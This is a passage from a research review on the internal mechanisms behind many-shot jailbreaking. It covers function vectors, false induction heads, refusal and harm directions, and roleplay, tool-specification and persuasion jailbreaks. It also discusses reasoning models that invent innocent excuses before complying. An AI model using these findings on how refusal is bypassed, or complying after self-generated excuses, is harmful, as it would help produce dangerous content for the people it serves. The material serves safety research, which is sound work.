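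*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea about function vectors by letting the final token attend to only one demonstration at a time. This produced one vector per example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means identical directions). Inserting the reconstructed vector also recovered most of the original's effect on the task.

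On ordinary tasks, the heads gave recent examples more weight in this sum, though interaction between the examples reduced this bias as their number grew. When some examples were ambiguous, the heads gave more weight to those that identified the task. The pair "put, put", for instance, could illustrate either the past tense or plain copying, but "go, went" fits only the past tense. In one test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous, and they received 32% of the attention without interaction between examples and 61% with it.

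This may explain why harmless and harmful demonstrations have different effects. An answer to a harmless request fits both the usual assistant and one that answers everything, while an answer to a harmful request fits only an assistant that answers everything. Heads that favour informative examples would then give harmful demonstrations more weight, and the preference for recent examples would make order matter, as Dai and Patel found. But these are extrapolations from word-pair tasks, and they don't explain why harmless demonstrations pushed Llama's compliance below its level with no demonstrations.

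### Beyond ten demonstrations

Most of this evidence comes from prompts with ten demonstrations or fewer. In a preliminary check on two tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the weighted sum still worked with 20 demonstrations. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) used Hendel and colleagues' method to extract task vectors from prompts with 60 examples. This shows that the method can be applied to longer prompts, but not that the same circuit alone carries the task in them.

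*Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) tests prompts with 10 to 100 demonstrations on three tasks: recognising whether one number divides another, whether one number is smaller than another, and whether one binary string comes before another. In Pythia-2.8B, the vectors for these tasks formed separate clusters with up to about 30 demonstrations, then gradually merged as more were added. All three tasks involve an ordering, so the vectors may have merged because the model was settling on something the tasks share. The clusters are also hard to interpret because, at each prompt length, all ten prompts used the same demonstrations with different queries.

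Task vectors may still work after their clusters merge. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if inserting it makes accuracy nearly as high as with the full prompt and higher than with the query alone. Applying that test at 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations would be more informative than plotting the clusters.

Wang and colleagues suggest that extra examples become redundant once the vector points clearly towards the task, which would explain why gains on harmless tasks level off. But in Anil and colleagues' tests, compliance was often still rising after 100 demonstrations. A vector for compliance might form more slowly, or it might form early but need many more examples to overcome refusal. Few-shot circuit studies can't distinguish these possibilities, and a limited search found no study that traced the circuits at hundreds of demonstrations.

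### False demonstrations and the heads that copy them

The circuit study closest to harmful compliance is about wrong answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, with all positive reviews labeled "negative", for example. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples assigned, so it was imitating the errors and not just becoming confused.

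Halawi and colleagues examined at which layers the false demonstrations took effect. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Predictions after correct and false demonstrations were about equally accurate in the early layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, their accuracy diverged around layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After false demonstrations, predictions from layer 16 were more accurate than the final output on all but one dataset, so the later layers made the answers worse, an effect the researchers call overthinking.

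"Overthinking the Truth" traced part of models' tendency to copy incorrect labels from a prompt to false induction heads. These heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current input, and make the model more likely to output those labels. If the examples label tomatoes and garlic as "sport", such a head attends to "sport" when the new input is "beet".

Removing five of these heads from GPT-J, about 1% of the total, reduced the gap in accuracy between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets. Accuracy after correct demonstrations hardly fell, and removing five random heads had little effect. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only a toy dataset, so the result didn't come from fitting them to the test tasks.

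However, most of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues note that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head's output may have disrupted the model in other ways. The role of the late heads was clearest in GPT-J, where removing all of them raised accuracy after false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.6%. In GPT-NeoX, removing them left accuracy at about 45%.

Removing the heads reduced the imitation of bad examples but left performance with good ones almost intact, which seems to count against the shared-circuit hypothesis. Halawi and colleagues suggest that models often process normal and harmful behaviour differently. But the same heads may copy any label, true or false. The models could often classify the inputs without any examples, so removing the heads might barely affect their accuracy when the labels were correct. A fairer test would be to remove them on a harmless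 task that a model can learn only from its examples.

In the same model, GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found the main function-vector heads in the early-middle layers, while the false induction heads were concentrated in later layers. This is mild evidence that the heads that identify a task are at least partly different from those that reproduce a wrong label.

Harmful compliance may work similarly. A model could move towards refusal in its middle layers until later heads, attending to the demonstrated replies, pushed it towards compliance. However, false induction heads copy false labels that are already in the prompt, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer to a new harmful request. The heads could supply the opening words of a compliant reply, but something else would have to produce the rest.

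### A toy model of many demonstrations

Anil and colleagues used the few-shot findings to build a toy mathematical model of long prompts, in which early layers gather information about each demonstration at its last token. One attention head then averages this information, and the remaining layers use the average to answer the final question. The model leads to a power law in two ways.

The first depends on averaging. Let v₁ to vₙ be the vectors that the head reads from n randomly chosen demonstrations. Its output is:

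hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose the vectors have mean v and covariance K, which describes how much they vary around the mean. Their average hₙ also has mean v, but its covariance is K/n, so hₙ gets closer to v as demonstrations accumulate.

Let f(x + hₙ) be the probability of a harmful response, where x represents the final question. A Taylor expansion approximates f near x + v using its slope D and its curvature H:

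f(x + hₙ) ≈ f(x + v) + D · (hₙ − v) + ½ (hₙ − v)ᵀ H (hₙ − v)

Averaged over random prompts, the slope term disappears, because hₙ is as likely to deviate from v in one direction as in the opposite one, on average. The curvature term remains, and its size depends on the covariance K/n:

average probability ≈ f(x + v) + Tr(HK) / 2n

Here Tr(HK) is a single number that combines curvature and variation. The paper's appendix omits the factor of ½, which changes the size of the last term but not its dependence on n. The gap between the average probability and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. If the limit is 80% and Tr(HK) is −0.8, the average probability is 70% at 4 demonstrations, 75% at 8 and 79% at 40.

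Under the formula, more demonstrations lower the probability of compliance if Tr(HK) is positive. With an ordinary S-shaped probability curve, this happens when the limit is below 50%, because a deviation towards compliance then raises the probability by more than an equal deviation away from it lowers the probability. Averaging alone also doesn't explain well why a model would almost never comply after a few demonstrations. In the toy model, even one demonstration gives the right vector on average, so only noise could cause the early failures.

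The second route to a power law avoids this difficulty. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among tokens, and some of it goes to the token that marks the start of the prompt. If that token has w times the weight of one demonstration, the demonstrations together receive this share:

share = n / (n + w)

When n is much larger than w, the missing share is about w/n, which again gives an exponent of 1. With a weight of 100, the start token gets most of the attention in a short prompt. The table's last column also uses my own assumption, which isn't in the appendix, that the log odds of compliance rise from −8 when the demonstrations receive no attention to +2 when they receive all of it.

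| Demonstrations | Share with w = 1 | Share with w = 100 | Chance of compliance with w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 75% |

A head like this could also make a model look Bayesian, even though the head would only be averaging and wouldn't represent a probability for each speaker. While n is much smaller than w, the share is close to n/w, so each demonstration adds about the same amount to the log odds. As n approaches w, each one adds less. Bigelow and colleagues needed a similar decline to fit their data.

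The toy model has no refusal component, so it can't explain how the demonstrations overcome refusal. It also assumes the limit f(x + v) instead of deriving it. If a model would refuse even with the perfect average vector added, the limit is close to zero and extra demonstrations don't help. GPT-OSS-20B might be such a model. The same mathematics would describe learning to translate, so the toy model is compatible with the shared-circuit hypothesis but isn't evidence for it.

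Later circuit studies also contradict some of its simplifications. The head gives every demonstration equal weight, so their order can't matter. Wang and colleagues found that real heads give more weight to recent and informative examples. Bakalova and colleagues found that examples affect each other's vectors. If this makes the vectors vary together, some of the variation won't average out, and the first route won't give a clean 1/n law. The exponent of 1 is also much steeper than many of the measured slopes, although a high floor could make those slopes look shallower. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

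### In-context learning as an implicit weight update

A rival explanation is that in-context learning is a kind of training that happens while the model reads the prompt. The weights don't change, but attention produces the same output as if they had.

The clearest case is linear regression, in which the model must infer a rule y = Wx from examples of x and y. Suppose W starts at zero. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes W in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. After one step with learning rate η, the result is:

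W = η · (y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ)

The prediction for a new input x is then Wx, which is:

prediction = η · sum over examples of yᵢ · (xᵢᵀx)

A simplified attention head without the usual normalisation can compute exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on a linear model. It compares the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs in proportion to the similarity. With examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.2, one step starting from zero gives the model a weight W of 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2. For an input of 3, both gradient descent and the attention head give 6.

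Wang and colleagues report that this rule is optimal for a single layer of such simplified attention on this task. Hendel and colleagues cite 2022 studies by Akyürek and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues, in which transformers trained from scratch on linear regression learned something similar to gradient descent. They also cite Damai Dai and colleagues, who reported evidence of a similar connection to gradient descent in language models on classification tasks.

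The argument is weakest in the step from regression to language models. Real attention normalises its weights, and real models contain other nonlinear parts. Wang and colleagues also found that function-vector heads attend to the examples that best identify the task, while the gradient rule favours those most similar to the new input. Under the gradient rule, the head's output after the dummy query "Plum" would be a prediction for "Plum", so it shouldn't help with "Corn", but it did in Hendel and colleagues' experiments.

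Yet some heads behave more like the gradient rule. Halawi and colleagues' false induction heads attend to examples from the same class as the new input, which is a form of retrieval by similarity. The implicit-update description may therefore suit classification better than tasks such as translation. It may also be compatible with function vectors in some cases, since both involve adding up contributions from individual examples.

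For refusal, this would mean that harmful demonstrations act like a brief round of fine-tuning on harmful answers, as Chen and colleagues propose. Demonstrations similar to the final request should then have the most influence, which fits Anil and colleagues' finding that examples about discrimination alone did not produce compliance with requests about deception.

The description is harder to reconcile with the effects of harmless demonstrations. Gradient descent changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. A safety-trained model already expects an assistant to answer harmless requests, so these demonstrations should cause only small updates. That fits the result for OLMo, where they did not significantly change harmful compliance, but not the results for Llama and Gemma, where they clearly reduced it.

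Even if the demonstrations acted as an implicit weight update, that wouldn't show how refusal changes inside the model, since fine-tuning could weaken either the model's recognition of harm or the link between that recognition and its response.

### Whether the same heads carry harmful compliance

A direct test of the shared-circuit hypothesis would need experiments on harmful demonstrations. Researchers could check whether a vector extracted from compliant demonstrations makes a safety-trained model answer a harmful request with no demonstrations in the prompt. They could also remove the function-vector heads identified on harmless tasks, then measure how well the model learns those tasks and how often it complies with harmful requests.

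A limited search found no study that has done either. Dai and Patel note that mechanistic research on in-context learning has typically studied generic tasks, personas or direct control of a model's internal vectors. Bigelow and colleagues come close by deriving steering directions from demonstrations of personality traits, but their work doesn't involve refusal. The weak effect of those directions would also be surprising if the demonstrations produced a clean task vector.

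## What happens to refusal, harm recognition and character inside the model

Studies of circuits start from the demonstrations and trace their effect through the model. Other researchers have started from refusal, finding directions in the residual stream that correspond to refusal and to harm, and measuring how several kinds of prompt affect them. Most of this research used roleplay, persuasion or other jailbreaks rather than demonstrations, so applying its results to many-shot prompting requires an extra assumption.

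### Three ways refusal could fail

A safety-trained model may comply with a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful (unrecognised harm). It may also represent the request as harmful but produce no refusal signal (a broken link), or produce a refusal signal that a stronger compliance signal overrides (outweighed refusal).

Measurements at two places in the prompt can help to distinguish these failures.

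| Failure | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal just before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised harm | Weak | Weak |
| Broken link | Normal | Weak |
| Outweighed refusal | Normal | Normal, with a stronger signal for compliance |

Outweighed refusal can look like a broken link, because a component that promotes compliance may write the opposite of the refusal vector to the residual stream. The two contributions then partly cancel, and the refusal signal looks weak.

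Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5. The next table uses invented values to compare harmful requests with harmless ones.

| Situation | Harmful request | Harmless request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal refusal | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Broken link | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance signal subtracts 7 from both | 3 | −5 | 8 |

The model complies with the harmful request in both of the last two rows, but only the broken link reduces the difference between the requests. This test works if the push towards compliance is about equally strong for both kinds of request, but harmful demonstrations may not push equally on both.

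### How researchers find and test a direction

The usual method is the subtraction of averages that Bigelow and colleagues used for steering, applied here to harmful and harmless requests:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If the averages were (5, 3) and (1, 3), r would be (4, 0). The first number separates the two kinds of request, and the second cancels out because it is the same for both. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers. A new prompt's score is the length of its vector along r:

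score = (h · r) / |r|

A high score shows only that the prompt's vector h resembles those of harmful requests along this direction. Harmful requests may also differ from harmless ones in vocabulary or subject, and the direction could reflect those differences. Researchers therefore test whether changing the vectors changes the model's behavior. They add the direction on harmless requests to see whether the model starts refusing, or remove it on harmful requests to see whether the model stops.

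Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction had a strong causal effect on refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, chose the most effective one for each model using a smaller set, and tested it on 100 new instructions of each kind. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, while removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests and led to unsafe answers.

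With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous. The added direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then produced a plausible reason. The response fits both explanations, so this experiment can't show whether the direction represents harm or only refusal.

These tests used single instructions, not many-shot prompts. Arditi and colleagues also studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text, found by automated search, that make models comply. They found that the suffixes interfere with the spread of the refusal direction from one token position to another, so the suffixes must change what some attention heads carry. Harmful demonstrations could do the same, but this result doesn't show that they do.

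### Several refusal directions, and where the weights are

Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that many directions inside a model can each produce refusal, and that together they form a cone with several dimensions. If so, a weaker signal along one direction doesn't show that refusal has weakened overall. Studies of many-shot prompts would need to measure several directions, or at least check that the chosen one still controls the model's behaviour in a long prompt.

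Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal in the weights instead. They used two pairs of models. Both models in a pair had the same architecture, but only one had received the safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the other model, then tested the hybrid on harmful prompts that the first had refused and the second had answered.

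Copying the weights of the MLPs, the components that process each token position separately, transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights. In a pair based on Qwen, the MLP weights produced 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the benchmark, and the attention weights produced 2 to 10. In a pair based on Llama, the MLP weights produced 4 to 21 and the attention weights 0 to 5. In all six searches that copied MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the most effective block to copy first.

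The attention heads that read demonstrations therefore probably influence refusal by changing the inputs to these MLPs. But copying weights reveals only what differs between the two models. A head that learned to carry information about harm during pretraining would be in both, so copying it would change little. The results don't show that attention is unimportant for refusal.

In five of the six searches, copying more layers from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusals, so the layers' effects were not simply additive. Refusal seems to depend on how layers work together, which makes it harder to infer from one disrupted component why a model complied. Zong and colleagues did not test many-shot prompts.

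### Harm and refusal as separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) resolved much of the ambiguity in the yoga example by using the markers that follow a user's message in a chat prompt and introduce the assistant's reply. Leaving out these markers reduced the rate at which models refused harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. Part of the decision to refuse apparently forms only after the request has ended.

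The researchers then compared the model's vectors at the last token of the request and at the last of the markers. They used two kinds of mistake: harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the vectors grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, and those for harmful requests that the model answered were similar to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker, the vectors grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

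Zhao and colleagues calculated a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The two were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

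To separate the two effects, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so it had to use an agreeable word to call a request harmful. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, reversing the harm direction produced "No", but reversing the refusal direction did not. The harm direction therefore affects how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether its reply sounds like a refusal.

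This makes the second explanation of the yoga response more likely. It also means that researchers who measured "harmfulness" at the final token of a prompt may have measured refusal instead.

### Whether jailbreaks hide the harm

Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to classify prompts that had jailbroken each model. The table gives the share of these prompts that the signal still classified as harmful.

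| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Written template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Persuasion, which rewords a request to make it seem justified, often kept the model from recognizing the harm, while suffixes almost never did. Templates, which place the request inside a longer text, often did so in Qwen2 but not in the Llama models. Jailbreaks therefore don't all work in the same way. The signal also correctly identified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it wasn't just classifying everything as harmful.

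None of these jailbreaks was a many-shot prompt. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment may be more relevant, because Chen and colleagues propose that harmful demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm signal at the end of the request hardly changed. If demonstrations work like fine-tuning, models should still recognise harm after harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel's results also suggest this, since their models responded differently to harmful and harmless demonstrations.

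Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning also had a limited effect on the refusal representation. This would fit better with refusal being outweighed than with a broken link. It is uncertain whether demonstrations have the same effect because, unlike fine-tuning, they don't change the model's weights.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* provides the main evidence that jailbreaks weaken harm recognition. The researchers tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models. They found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak lowered the harm signal and how often it worked. If lost harm recognition were the main cause of compliance, the jailbreaks that reduced it most should generally have worked most often.

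The researchers first took their harm direction from the marker at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues later found that models mainly represent refusal. The direction may therefore have captured refusal rather than harm. The researchers were aware of this possibility and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. This makes the result more credible, although the average still includes the marker.

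One of the jailbreaks in the same study was a few-shot prompt, which worked on 87% to 99% of the requests, depending on the model. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers calculated the average change it caused in the model's vectors. They then subtracted this change while the model processed other prompts that had worked, including jailbreaks of different types. Subtracting the few-shot change reduced the average success rate from 100% to between 0% and 7%, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%.

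A few-shot prompt and jailbreaks with very different content therefore seem to share some internal effect. This is some reason to apply findings about other jailbreaks to demonstrations. But the study doesn't describe any many-shot prompts, and hundreds of demonstrations could have additional effects.

### Roleplay and the link from harm to refusal

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Chowdhury, Chang and Li provide the most direct evidence for a broken link. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, and presented both requests plainly and inside four roleplay prompts. Depending on the model, the models tested refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests when these were presented plainly, but only 0% to 10.4% in roleplay, averaged over the four prompts.

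Subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a contrast, d. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the contrast in plain prompts remained under roleplay:

retention = (d_roleplay · d_plain) / |d_plain|²

A retention of 1 means that roleplay left the contrast at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remained there. For requests that the models refused only in plain prompts, retention in the later layers was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request and between 0.09 and 0.14 where the response begins. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but little of this distinction remained when they began to answer.

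If many-shot prompting pushed the model towards compliance equally strongly for harmful and harmless requests, the push would cancel out in the subtraction and leave the contrast unchanged. The weaker contrast therefore fits a broken link better than it fits the simplest version of the idea that refusal is outweighed. Chowdhury and colleagues more cautiously describe it as a pattern across positions, not an identified mechanism.

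When the models kept refusing under roleplay, retention at the start of the response was only 0.26 to 0.30. Models can apparently keep refusing after losing most of this contrast, then stop refusing after a further, smaller loss. If harmful demonstrations weakened the contrast gradually, a model could keep refusing for a long time before its behaviour changed. This is speculative, because Chowdhury and colleagues compared different requests rather than weakening the contrast step by step.

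Another weakness of the comparison is that, for the Llama and Qwen models, only the plain prompts began with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Gemma received no such instruction in either case and showed the same pattern, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result.

Chowdhury and colleagues then tried to restore the lost contrast. With the best settings, the model again refused every request that it had stopped refusing under roleplay. They treat this result as exploratory because they used the same requests to calculate the change and to test it.

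A more demanding experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on new requests. The team replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with the outputs those heads produced when the prompt lacked the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points, and replacing random heads had no comparable effect. The reverse replacement, which used outputs from a prompt with the scenario, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. These heads contribute to the scenario's effect, but other components must contribute too.

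A model can also start refusing again without regaining the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One change based on the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An experiment on many-shot prompts would therefore need to include harmless test requests, since a general increase in refusals would be little evidence of harm recognition.

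The main experiments contain no many-shot prompts. Roleplay prompts tell the model which part to play and how to respond, whereas in many-shot prompts the model has to infer this from the demonstrations. The same internal link could fail in both cases, but different attention heads might be responsible.

### Tool descriptions and the effect of format

Even text with no harmful content can weaken the refusal signal. AI agents receive descriptions of the tools they can use, usually as a structured list of each tool's name and inputs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 58% of harmful requests in an ordinary chat but only 3% of the same requests when its prompt also contained an agent's role, instructions and tools.

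They scored harmful and harmless requests along a refusal direction taken from ordinary chats. The table shows the probability that a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 would mean that the score couldn't separate the two kinds of request at all.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
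| Chat extended to the length of the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent prompt with structured tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |

The structured format had a large effect, compared with a small one for length alone. Replacing the meaningful words in the descriptions with invented ones made little difference if the format stayed the same. These results are evidence against the context-length account, at least for prompts of this length. As in the roleplay study, a constant shift towards compliance can't explain the result, because lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change their order.

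A general cue to respond is not enough to explain the many-shot effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to associate the structured format with taking action, and a long series of answered requests might likewise become a cue to answer the next one. Harmless demonstrations would then provide the same cue, but in Dai and Patel's experiments they made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with harmful requests.

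To test the cause directly in Llama, the team also calculated how the structured format changed the model's vectors and subtracted that change while the model responded. The refusal rate rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool use fell from 95% to 45%. When they doubled the strength of the subtraction, 77.5% of the outputs were malformed, so the intervention only worked within a narrow range.

In Llama, the direction calculated from ordinary chats separated the requests in agent prompts with a value of 0.740, while a direction calculated from agent prompts did so with a value of 0.834. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from using a direction that no longer fitted the prompt. Pan and colleagues tested no many-shot prompts, but a refusal direction taken from short chats could have the same problem after hundreds of demonstrations.

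### Following the signals through a text

Most of these measurements compare complete prompts with each other, so they don't show how harm and refusal signals change as a model reads more evidence. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) followed such changes sentence by sentence in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Yong and Bach studied models that had received extra training in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The models rarely gave harmful answers before this training, but afterward they did so 60% to 95% of the time. Often, the model first invented an innocent reason for the request, such as that the user might be curious or writing a story. Yet when asked to classify the same requests, the models correctly labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

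In a detailed example from the model s1.1-7B, sentences containing an invented excuse reduced the signal for perceived harm and increased the signal for compliance. The paper describes the sign of the harm score inconsistently, which makes this example hard to interpret. More convincingly, the model could return to refusing when the researchers strengthened the perceived-harm direction after such a sentence.

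A model may therefore fail to recognise harm and also have its tendency to refuse outweighed. It can also classify a request as unsafe when asked, even though its internal harm signal is too weak to prevent compliance. Correct answers to questions about harm do not prove that the model is recognising harm normally while it responds to a request.

Yong and Bach did not use many-shot prompts, and reasoning that excuses a request differs from demonstrations of compliance, but their method would also suit many-shot prompting. Researchers could add one demonstration at a time, measuring the harm signal at the end of the final request and the refusal signal at the start of the response. If the refusal signal gradually fell while the harm signal held steady, that would support the idea that many-shot prompting breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The evidence would be stronger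 if the difference in refusal signal between harmful and harmless requests also shrank.

### Learning which speaker is the assistant

The "banana" and "orange" experiment by Anil and colleagues did track an internal change during a conversation, but the change concerned speaker labels rather than harm or refusal. The vectors at the new labels came to match the usual roles even when the assistant spoke first, which is unusual in training data. In one such conversation, the model initially assigned the two labels to the wrong roles, then corrected this as the conversation continued. Latent inference predicts this kind of revision, in which a reasonable initial assumption changes as evidence accumulates.

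With the standard labels, the match hardly changed because the model could already identify each speaker. Many-shot prompting also works with those labels, so learning the labels can't be what makes refusal fail. Learning them also took only a few exchanges, which is too fast to explain why harmful compliance often continued to rise after more than a hundred demonstrations. The measurement shows that a model can learn from context who is speaking, but the character account also requires it to learn what that speaker is like.

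### Directions for character

Researchers have looked for character inside models with methods similar to those used for refusal. Yong and Bach took their procedure from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. The procedure pairs instructions that encourage a trait with instructions that suppress it. The direction is the difference between the model's average vectors over the responses to each kind of instruction.

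Yong and Bach used this procedure to find a compliance direction. Before s1.1-7B began its responses to harmful requests, its vectors had a strongly positive compliance score, while those of the model it was trained from had a strongly negative one. Yong and Bach interpret this as a more compliant persona. The change came from training, so this result doesn't show that demonstrations produce the same persona.

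*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant persona to a single internal direction, which seems to represent properties of the Assistant and of the character types it draws on. Deliberate prompting can move a model away from the Assistant end of this axis, and the model can also drift away from it during some natural conversations. This makes the character account more plausible, because context can change a measurable internal representation of the model's character.

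If a model moved further from the Assistant end with every harmful demonstration and also complied more often, even that strong correlation would be weak evidence that the movement caused the compliance. A direction that only recorded the number of exchanges would also correlate with compliance, because both rise as the prompt gets longer. This concern is realistic, because Liu and colleagues found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B that accompanied misaligned answers, with no good evidence that it caused them.

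A better comparison would keep the number of demonstrations fixed and vary their content. If the character account explains Dai and Patel's results, harmless demonstrations should move Llama and Gemma back towards the Assistant end, and harmful ones should move them away. In OLMo, where harmless demonstrations had no significant effect on compliance, those demonstrations should either leave the model's position unchanged or move it without affecting refusal. Researchers could then move the model back towards the Assistant end after a long series of harmful demonstrations. If it refused harmful requests again while still answering harmless ones, that would support the account.

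The roleplay experiments give only limited support to the character account. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each roleplay prompt into a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and a final part with the task and rules. Adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the final part raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the final part to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Explicitly describing a character therefore contributed less than the situation and the instructions. However, the scenario may itself imply a certain kind of speaker, and compliance was already high before the persona was added, which left less room for it to rise.

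If demonstrations change the model's character, the model should probably still recognise harm. A novelist needs to know that poison is dangerous to write a poisoner's dialogue, and a model needs similar knowledge to continue the replies of an unscrupulous assistant. A normal harm signal with a weak refusal signal would therefore fit a change of character better than a general loss of harm recognition would. The same pattern could also arise without any change of character, if attention heads that attend to the demonstrated replies prevented the harm signal from producing a refusal.

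## What safety training changes and what it leaves

Safety training can also test whether the same circuits produce harmful compliance and ordinary in-context learning. If they do, training that stops compliance from growing with the number of demonstrations should also make a model worse at learning harmless tasks from its prompt. If the model can still learn those tasks as well as before, the two abilities are separable, at least in practice.

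The important distinction is between training that only raises the intercept and training that also flattens the slope. A flatter slope would mean that training has changed either how the model learns from demonstrations or how that learning affects its response.

### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of insults at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the NLL of deceptive responses during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, and reinforcement learning raised it more, but neither reduced the slope.

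The rise in NLL during reinforcement learning could have been an artefact of overconfidence. This kind of training tends to make a model more confident in its preferred wording, which lowers the probability of all other text, including insults. To test this, the researchers raised Claude 2.0's temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens. NLL was lowest at a temperature of 1.3, but the drop was small compared with the rise during training, so overconfidence explains little of the rise.

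A higher intercept can still help. If the floor is zero, a 10% rise in the starting NLL multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 1.2 when α is 0.5 and by about 2.6 when α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but doubt it is a long-term solution.

The evidence for an unchanged slope is not very precise. The plotted NLL of the insults stayed between roughly 100 and 160 during reinforcement learning, and a modest change in slope would be hard to see in such a narrow range. Still, there is no sign in later models that ordinary training solves the problem, since Claude Opus 4 did no better than Claude Opus 3 on Anthropic's many-shot test.

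### Llama before and after training as an assistant

Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained as an assistant. They fitted their Bayesian law to results on six tests. Three tests used yes/no questions about malign personality traits, and one used harmful requests from HarmBench. The other two were harmless. CREAK tests whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

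They concluded that training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make it harder to learn from demonstrations. In their fits, the trained model initially gave the harmful behaviours a lower probability than the base model did, but with enough demonstrations that probability approached 1 in both models.

The other fitted parameters make this conclusion less clear. The table gives the efficiency E (the evidence taken from each example) and p₁, the ceiling on the probability of the demonstrated response. (The personality tests have two ceilings each, one for answers that match the trait and one for answers that don't.)

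| Test | E, base | E, trained | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
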